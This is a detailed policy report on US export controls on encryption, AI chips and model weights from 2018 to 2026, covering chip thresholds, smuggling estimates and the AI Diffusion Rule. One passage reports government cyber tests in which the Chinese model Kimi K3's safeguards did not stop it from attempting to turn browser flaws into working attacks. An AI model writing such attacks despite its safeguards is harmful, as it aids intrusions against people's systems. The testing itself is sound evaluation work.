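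The controls did not keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. They may have kept it for several years from ordinary users abroad, who used whatever encryption came with their browser, but the intelligence agencies have not published evidence of what they gained. The controls also left a security flaw that researchers found in 2015. Many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which let attackers weaken the connections of people using modern browsers.

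Export controls on encryption are a good guide to controlling open-weight models, which are just as hard to recall as published encryption software, but a poor guide to controlling weights that a company keeps on its own servers. A competent mathematician anywhere could write an encryption program from published research, whereas building a frontier model also requires the chips to train it.

### The 2018 act and the foreign direct product rule

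The Export Administration Act of 1979 expired for good in 2001. For the next 17 years, presidents kept the export regulations in force by declaring a national emergency under a different law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the regulations a permanent legal basis. It also required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed control, and that November BIS sought public comment on a list of candidates that included AI. In January 2020 BIS began requiring a licence to export a narrow kind of AI software, used to train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images.

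The act treats American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as a national security requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) cites this policy to explain the chip controls. Leadership is a broader aim than keeping a rival from building a particular weapon, and it can support arguments for more sales as well as fewer. Restrictions that cut American chipmakers' foreign sales also reduce the money they have for research.

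US controls also apply to goods after they leave the country. According to the National Academies, no other CoCom member required permission for re-exports in the way the United States did. The EAR cover some foreign-made goods too, including those that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts.

The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, can apply to products with no American parts. A foreign-made item can be subject to the EAR if its maker used certain American technology or software to produce it, or made it in a factory whose essential equipment is a product of that technology. The rule applies only to specified products, destinations or buyers.

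BIS showed how far the rule could reach when it acted against Huawei, which mainly made phones and telecoms equipment. It put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, cutting the company off from most American goods. But Huawei could still design its own chips and have TSMC make them in Taiwan. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American equipment. That August it extended the rule to other companies' chips if they were made with American technology and the seller knew they were for Huawei. TSMC, which used American equipment throughout its factories, stopped supplying Huawei in September.

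Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. The United States had stopped a sale between a Taiwanese company and a Chinese one, even though the contract had no American party and the goods did not pass through an American port. It could do this because advanced chip factories could not run without American equipment. The rule's reach would shrink if Chinese companies learned to make that equipment.

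## Chip controls from October 2022, and how well they held

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced licence requirements for advanced AI chips going to China and for the equipment Chinese factories would need to make their own. The rule covered every buyer in China, whereas earlier restrictions, such as those on Huawei, had named particular companies. BIS argued that the Chinese government's merging of civilian and military industry made it hard to tell which items were meant for weapons. It wanted to keep advanced computing out of nuclear and missile design, military planning and mass surveillance. It reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make the most advanced processors and memory.

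The rule took effect within two weeks. When companies complained, BIS replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

### The interconnect test and its replacement

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. It had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, a measure known as interconnect bandwidth. It also had to score at least 4,800 when its speed, in trillions of operations a second, was multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The bandwidth condition was aimed at training, in which thousands of chips work on one model and pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip until that year, met both conditions, with a bandwidth of exactly 600 gigabytes a second and a score of 4,992.

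Nvidia could therefore avoid the rule by lowering either figure. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and the H100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second. Engineers could recover much of the lost performance by arranging the work so that the chips communicated less. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. By then Chinese companies had had about a year to buy them. BIS had earlier refused a delay half that long because it feared stockpiling.

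The 2023 revision dropped the interconnect test and defined total processing performance (TPP) precisely:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps a second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 989.5 trillion steps, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,800. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, which the rule doesn't count. A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and the H100's is more than three times that.

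A limit on TPP alone would have left another loophole. Nvidia could have split the A100's design into two smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 2,500. Both would fall below the 4,800 limit, and a customer could buy twice as many. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Halving a chip halves both its TPP and its area, so the density stays at about 6. The rule requires a licence for any data-centre chip with a density of 5.92 or more and a TPP of at least 1,600, so both halves would need one.

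Exporters of somewhat weaker data-centre chips must notify BIS before shipping to an arms-embargoed country. BIS then has 25 days to decide whether the sale needs a licence. The rule covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Consumer chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below all of these limits. It performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Because the chip is full-size, its density is only about 2.9.

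| Nvidia chip | TPP | Exchange with other chips (gigabytes a second) | Density | Licence for China, 2022 test | Licence for China, 2023 test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

One H100 has nearly seven times the TPP of an H20. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running a finished model. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each new word, and the H20 reads its memory faster. TPP does not measure memory speed. China had probably bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for them too. Later sales of the H20 and the stronger H200 became subject to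 negotiation.

### Subsidiaries and front companies

The original rule applied to goods going to China, so a Chinese company could have a subsidiary elsewhere place the order. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited press reports that companies were doing this and also using data centres outside China. It responded with the worldwide licence requirement for companies with parents in embargoed countries. According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the revision also required licences for several dozen countries through which chips might be diverted, though officials would normally approve them. Malaysia and Singapore were not among those countries. A seller could still ship to a company there without a licence if the company had no parent in an embargoed country and the seller had no reason to suspect a forbidden use.

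A front company can meet the first condition on paper. The largest prosecution so far concerns employees of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. US prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a company that, according to the indictment, had no room to store or use most of what it ordered. Brokers allegedly sent the servers on to China, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth there, all from April and May 2025. In a smaller case involving Hao Global, a plea agreement indicates that 1,776 chips reached China.

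The allegations about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, rest on reporting by Bloomberg. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, Bloomberg found, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Bloomberg also reported scrutiny of the chief executive's ties to China. The gap does not prove that the chips went to China, since they could be in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia did not count.

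In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending its restrictions on listed organisations to any company in which they owned at least half. Within two months, during trade talks with China, it suspended the rule until November 2026.

### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most thorough estimate. It puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI compute in China and about 3 percent of the world's.

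Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first listed the publicly alleged cases, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled up the result to account for undiscovered cases. The total depends heavily on how much smuggling investigators are assumed to have found. If 130,000 of the alleged chips really arrived, the total would be 1.3 million if investigators had found a tenth of all smuggling, 520,000 if they had found a quarter, and about 160,000 if they had found 80 percent. Epoch AI took a quarter as its central guess, partly because studies suggest that tax authorities detect a similar share of tax evasion, but nobody knows whether the same is true of chip smuggling. Supermicro and Megaspeed also account for nearly nine-tenths of the listed total.

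The second method starts from the sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's yearly sales, then added an estimate for buyers who import chips directly. The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000.

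The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, had pioneered the second method. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who reported their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 processors per server listing and 400 per single-card listing. Taken at face value, these claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they do not have.

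| Estimate | Period | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS estimate forward, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its market model from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS estimate would affect all three.

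Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A sixfold difference on one product is hard to dismiss, although trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* summarises a Financial Times investigation, which found sales contracts and company documents pointing to about $1 billion of smuggled chips in three months of 2025. These included the B200, a newer and faster chip than the H100.

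Smuggling on this scale would exceed China's legal purchases from foreign companies, which ChinaTalk puts at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents. The controls have not kept the best chips out of China, but they still burden Chinese companies, because buyers of smuggled chips pay up to twice the normal price and cannot count on the manufacturer's support.

### What BIS can enforce

BIS is a small agency for this task. In 2024 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, and its budget was about $190 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. BIS received $44 million more for fiscal year 2026 and began hiring agents and overseas officers, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). It has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than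 double its enforcement team.

Its biggest recent penalties concerned chip-making and fell on established companies. Applied Materials, an American maker of factory equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over equipment it had assembled in South Korea and re-exported without licences. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 to unlicensed exports and faced penalties of $140 million for supplying a customer that was an alias for a Chinese military university. Established companies keep records and have assets to lose, while the front companies in the smuggling cases may have neither. The front companies' customers are also in China, where American investigators have no authority.

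### Chinese chips after the controls

The controls on chip-making have had a clearer effect than those on chip sales. Huawei's best chips depend on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes SMIC as stuck at an older generation of production technology because it cannot buy the equipment for newer ones. Even on very generous assumptions about output, the Council expects the total computing power of Huawei's chips to fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027.

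Epoch AI makes a similar forecast but thinks the immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor. The United States restricted exports of this memory in December 2024. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. As Chinese memory production grows, Huawei's weaker processors would become the main limit, and Epoch AI expects them to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. Both forecasts depend on guesses about factories that publish little information.

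The October 2022 rule deserves only part of the credit, because the Dutch government had blocked sales of the most advanced lithography machines to China since 2019. These machines print the patterns on chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

The best public measurements in 2026 are of hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on short tasks and on simulated networks. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed during the year. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes some of the closed models.

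AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models between steps 28 and 29. A human expert would need about twenty hours for the whole attack. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms, so real targets would be harder.

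The second test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Each model had to turn a flaw into a working attack, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. At the hardest stage, where an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the flaws, while the leading American models succeeded on an average of 20.

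These results are consistent with AISI's finding of a narrowing gap, because Chinese models can improve quickly and still be well behind on the hardest tasks. The gap may also be larger in cyber skills than it is overall. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could explain this. American models usually refuse to write attacks, so a developer who relied on distillation would have few such answers to train on. In November 2025 CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on software engineering, science and mathematics as well. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but it was only a modest advance on an earlier DeepSeek model and still trailed the leading American models.

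### Did the controls slow China down?

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. Executives have reasons to complain, since shortages excuse weak results. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model, which is harder to discount, attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having used less training compute than the leading closed models.

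The 660,000 H100-equivalents in the smuggling estimates would be enough, if gathered in one place, for roughly sixteen or more simultaneous three-month training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. The controls are therefore unlikely to stop a determined Chinese company from training one large model. They more plausibly limit how many experiments it can run beforehand and how many customers it can serve afterwards.

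Critics say the controls have mainly pushed China to build substitutes. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, but he is right that they create this incentive. Chinese buyers who cannot rely on American supply have good reason to put up with Huawei's weaknesses, and their orders fund its next chip. But Huawei has so far replaced only a small part of what Nvidia could have sold. China was also subsidising its chip industry long before October 2022, so some of Huawei's progress would have happened anyway.

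DeepSeek is the usual example of substitution through better engineering. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s and wrote its own software to cope with the slow connections between them. This shows that a shortage can encourage efficiency. But the H800 was legal to sell to China until the 2023 revision, so V3 is better evidence against the interconnect test than against the current controls.

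It may be too early to separate the effect of the controls from other influences on Chinese models. American developers were ahead before the rule and have since raised far more money. Distillation may have narrowed the gap while the controls widened it, and smuggled and rented chips weakened the controls. The studies of the Basel Convention could compare many pairs of countries that joined at different times, but there is only one China to study, and nobody can observe how its developers would have done with free access to Nvidia's chips.

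There is a strong case that the controls slowed China's domestic chip production, because researchers can point to the equipment and memory it lacks. The case that they slowed its AI models relies on the developers' own accounts and the reasonable assumption that more compute would have helped. The size of that effect is unknown, and a lead measured in months could disappear without anyone knowing whether the controls had prolonged it.

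## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025: limits for every country and the first control on model weights

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 concentrated on China and other arms-embargoed countries. A company in Poland or Brazil could usually buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, capped how much computing power most countries could import, and, for the first time, controlled the weights of AI models.

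BIS had earlier worried that even a few chips could help an embargoed country's army. By 2025 it also worried about large clusters of chips in friendly countries, because someone might divert the chips, and a thief who copied a model's weights once could send them anywhere. But BIS still wanted to let the technology go abroad, because American developers needed data centres there to serve foreign customers, and it expected foreign companies to find uses for AI that American ones would miss. It therefore combined a worldwide licence requirement with large exceptions. It also extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to every destination, so that the requirement would cover chips made in Taiwan.

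### Three groups of countries

The rule sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers soon called tiers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, for example, uses "Tier 1" and "Tier 2". Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries in the middle group.

| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
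| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States and 18 allies | No licence if the buyer certified that it would follow the rules | No licence for companies based there, under security conditions |
| Most other countries | Small orders without a licence, larger ones up to a limit | BIS would normally refuse a licence to companies based there |
| Country Group D:5 and Macau | BIS would normally refuse a licence | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

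The 18 allies were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS said it chose places whose governments worked to prevent diversion and whose companies would use AI in ways that served shared security interests. It did not publish an assessment of each country.

A company's nationality mattered as well as its location. If a Polish company ordered chips for an office in Berlin, it could not use the exception for Germany, because Poland was in the middle group.

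### The country allocation in numbers

Each country in the middle group had the same total allocation for 2025 through 2027, 790 million TPP, regardless of population, so India and Luxembourg had the same limit. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the allocation came to roughly 50,000 H100s.

If each chip ran at 40 percent of its peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic figure for a large training run, the full allocation would perform:

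50,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 5 million seconds, or two months. A country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could therefore have trained a model large enough for the rule to control its weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the allocation as enough for any model "short of the frontier". A model of that size could fit this description by 2027, because the bureau expected the leading developers to be using much larger clusters by then.

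BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation and refuse them afterwards. Chips that broke down or left the country would no longer count towards the allocation. BIS could double the allocation, to about 100,000 H100s, if the country's government gave assurances that it would protect the chips.

Small orders did not count towards a country's limit. A company could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s, as long as it bought directly from the exporter and certified that it had stayed within its yearly limit. Thirty unrelated companies could together have imported another 50,000 H100s in one year. Each company's limit covered its whole corporate family, so a parent company could not import more by setting up subsidiaries, but a smuggler could have tried using front companies that hid their common owner.

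### Authorised companies

A company that wanted more chips could apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security to become a "validated end user", a buyer vetted in advance. According to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a validated end user's chips did not count towards the country's allocation. There were two types of authorisation for data centres, a national one for a single country and a universal one for companies based in the United States or the 18 allies.

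| Way to obtain chips in a middle-group country | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year for each company | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP for the whole country to the end of 2027 | 50,000 |
| National authorisation | For each company in each country, 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
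| Universal authorisation | A share of the company's own computing power | No fixed number |

BIS set the national limits so that an authorised company would stay about a year behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. Even so, 320,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could perform about 10²⁷ operations in three months.

The universal authorisation limited where a company could put its computing power. An American cloud company with chips equal to a million H100s had to keep at least half of them in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them. A Japanese company of the same size faced the same limits on middle-group countries but did not have to keep half its chips in Japan.

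The American company could thus have installed more chips in Malaysia than Malaysia's entire allocation. A Malaysian company could have built an even larger cluster under a national authorisation, but it needed a separate approval for each country where it operated. Under the rule's guidelines, approval also depended on an arrangement between the company's government and the United States, so a host government could block a local applicant by refusing one. But the rule gave the host government no right to decide on each shipment, which the Basel Convention gives importing states.

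### Guards, audits and the distance to the server

Authorised companies had to meet detailed security standards, which appear in the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). An outside auditor would certify each year that their data centres met US government standards for highly sensitive data. Server rooms could not have windows. Each company needed round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system that would bring a response within fifteen minutes. It could not allow former employees of the Chinese government unescorted access or depend on Chinese-made AI chips. Twice a year, it had to report how many chips it had and where they were.

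A company applying for a national authorisation also had to explain how it could prove that its chips were still in the approved country. AGORA's text suggests measuring how quickly the chips answer a signal from a secure server nearby. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second cannot be more than about 200 kilometres from the server. A slower answer doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy.

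For the weights of the most advanced models, companies had to limit how fast data could leave their systems. If a connection was fast enough to copy the weights out in six months or less, the company had to replace open access with a narrow set of permitted requests. For a two-terabyte model, this would apply to any connection faster than about 130 kilobytes a second, which is slower than ordinary home broadband.

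The rule also covered some rented computing power. Without permission, an authorised company could not train a model above the weights threshold in a middle-group country or rent out chips for such training to a customer based in one. It could still rent out chips for running finished models, and foreign customers could still use American models over a network. The rule included a warning for cloud companies that trained a model above the threshold for the American subsidiary of a foreign firm, because the subsidiary might send the weights to its parent.

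### ECCN 4E091 and the moving threshold

The control on weights had its own entry on the Commerce Control List, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. It covered the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) if training took 10²⁶ operations or more. Later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose training compute as its measure because it tends to rise with a model's abilities and because developers plan it before they start training. BIS accepted that a better measure might appear. It said government experts agreed that the next generation of models, trained with 10²⁶ operations, would make it significantly easier to do things that threaten US national security. It thought a lower threshold would be pointless, since weaker models were already on servers around the world and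 foreign developers could supply them.

A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could store such weights in a middle-group country if the facility met the main security standards. OpenAI, for example, could have run its models on its own servers in Malaysia, but it would have needed a licence to give the weights to a Malaysian company, and BIS would normally have refused one. The rule also exempted permanent employees of American and allied companies from the deemed-export licence requirement, so a laboratory could keep Chinese engineers working on its models.

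Open-weight models were exempt, whatever their size. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It concluded that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups used them to study safety, and small companies had built many of the leading translation programs on them. Anyone could also adapt an open model with limited further training without the result becoming controlled.

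The exemption for open models also affected closed ones. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model if they could download a better one, so the rule released any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. If C is that number of operations, the threshold was in effect:

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and C

If government experts had found that matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer have needed a licence. Developers could determine whether a model was exempt themselves or ask BIS to decide. The compute figure would have been hard to settle, because a skilled team may need far less compute than a weaker one to reach the same result. A Chinese laboratory could also have loosened the American control by releasing a strong enough open model.

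*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that such exemptions made the control "largely symbolic". This is partly right, because a developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing its weights, which would put them beyond anyone's control. But companies that sell access to closed models have strong commercial reasons not to publish their weights, and the security standards would have applied to the copies they kept abroad.

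### Weights trained outside the United States

BIS also claimed authority over some weights that had never been in the United States. Its new foreign direct product rule covered closed models above the threshold if the developer had trained them abroad on advanced chips subject to US export rules. Since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips with American technology, the rule would have covered such models trained in nearly every large data centre outside China.

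Suppose a company in the United Arab Emirates trained a closed model in Abu Dhabi with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on H100s. It would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a partner in Brazil, even though no American company was involved in the transfer, and BIS would normally have refused. A French developer could have sent its weights to its own secure server in Brazil without a licence.

Such a rule would have been difficult to enforce. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of servers, but a developer in Abu Dhabi could send model weights to Brazil without any American official knowing. BIS would have depended on companies to comply for fear of losing access to American chips.

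### Objections to the rule

The middle group included many American allies and partners, such as Poland, Portugal, Israel and Singapore. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group. On the day BIS announced the rule, the European Commission said it was concerned about the limits on the other 17, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

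According to BIS's explanation of the rule, a middle-group country could double its allocation through government assurances, and its companies could seek their own authorisations. But the rule set out no procedure for a country to join the top group. By contrast, a country can enter the Basel Convention's Annex VII by joining the OECD.

Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. BIS issued the rule without first publishing a draft for comment, but it gave companies 120 days to comply and accepted comments during that time. The Federal Register (2025) recorded 67 comments.

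BIS estimated that the rule would add 800 submissions and that one licence application would take about half an hour to fill in. At that rate, all 800 would take about 400 hours. This may be a fair estimate of the time spent on forms, but it leaves out most of the cost of compliance, such as audits, background checks and changes to buildings. BIS was also already short of staff and would have had to process the extra submissions.

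In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones. BIS had tried to reduce this risk by announcing the limits three years ahead, so that buyers could plan. It also barred authorised companies from depending on Chinese AI chips, which gave them a reason to stay with American suppliers. The risk was small in the short run, because Huawei made too few chips to replace Nvidia's. It was more serious over a decade, because a government that expects a foreign supplier to ration chips has good reason to pay for an alternative, even an inferior one.

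### The decision not to enforce it

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It told enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration's reasons were similar to those of the critics. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

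Nobody observed the rule's effects. No country reached an enforced limit on its allocation, and BIS never applied the control on weights to a real transfer. Claims that the rule would have kept frontier models secure or driven customers to China are therefore predictions.

BIS issued three pieces of guidance on the day of the announcement. One warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably obtained them in breach of those rules. Another explained when existing end-use controls could apply to AI training. For example, an exporter could need a licence to supply chips to a cloud company if the exporter knew the company would use them to train a model for a Chinese customer, and that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The third listed warning signs of diversion and checks that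 sellers should make on new customers.

The guidance set no country limits and did not control model weights as such. Most countries could again buy advanced chips without a numerical cap, although the older licence requirements remained. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS still had to withdraw the Diffusion Rule and said it would do so through a notice in the Federal Register.

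## Negotiated sales and data centres abroad, May 2025 to autumn 2026

The Trump administration decided who could have advanced chips case by case, by country, company and sometimes chip model, and did not replace the AI Diffusion Rule with another set of limits for every country. These decisions were often part of a wider bargain over trade or investment. The law firm Miller & Chevalier says that export controls, which had mainly served national security, were increasingly used as a tool of foreign policy in this period.

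BIS had still not formally withdrawn the old rule by mid-2026, so an advanced chip legally needed a licence for every destination. But *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) explains that BIS enforced the requirement only for certain groups of countries, including China and most of the Gulf, and for companies with a parent in an embargoed country. BIS had set this policy through guidance, so it could change the policy without writing a new rule.

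### The H20: a ban, a reversal and few sales

In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, and the company disclosed a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). In July the government said it would grant the licences. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the legal basis for this payment was doubtful. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation on the payment.

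The reversal brought Nvidia little revenue. Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible hidden access to its chips and discouraged purchases. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s, or a few thousand chips.

### Conditions for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, with more and faster memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials had apparently concluded that selling China an older chip while keeping the newest ones back could slow its effort to replace Nvidia. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler argued publicly, in a statement published with the rule, that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry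 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The January 2026 rule turned the announcement into licensing policy. An application gets case-by-case review only if the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, has a TPP below 21,000, and has a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The 2023 test had set no limit on memory speed.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | Case-by-case review for China |
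| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X falls just below the TPP ceiling, which suggests that officials set the ceiling to fit existing products rather than a measured level of danger.

The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security caps the total processing power of each chip model sent to China and Macau at half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States since the model's launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American buyers, it could send 500,000 to China, or a third of the two countries' combined purchases. The cap protects American supply better than it limits China, because it counts all past American sales of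 a chip, including those made years before China was allowed to buy it.

Other conditions concern what happens after delivery. The Chinese buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its customers. If it rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of the remote users in China, Russia and six other countries. Unless BIS agrees, the operator may not share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application. These conditions go further than BIS's general policy on rented computing power at the time. They are also hard to enforce, because BIS has to learn about a data centre in Shanghai from the exporter, which gets its information from the customer.

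### How a Taiwanese chip becomes an American import

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS still reviews applications to ship it directly from there to China with a presumption of denial. To qualify for the easier review, Nvidia must bring the chips to the United States, where an independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as stated.

The day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of chips in this class. The tariff does not apply to chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips that enter the country only for testing on their way to China are not exempt, so the testing requirement presumably makes them subject to the tariff, as Covington (2026), another law firm,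 points out. The government collects its 25 percent when the chips enter the country, so the charge is not an export tax, at least in form.

This route also reportedly made officials in Beijing worry that the chips might acquire hidden vulnerabilities while on American territory, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

### What Nvidia shipped to China

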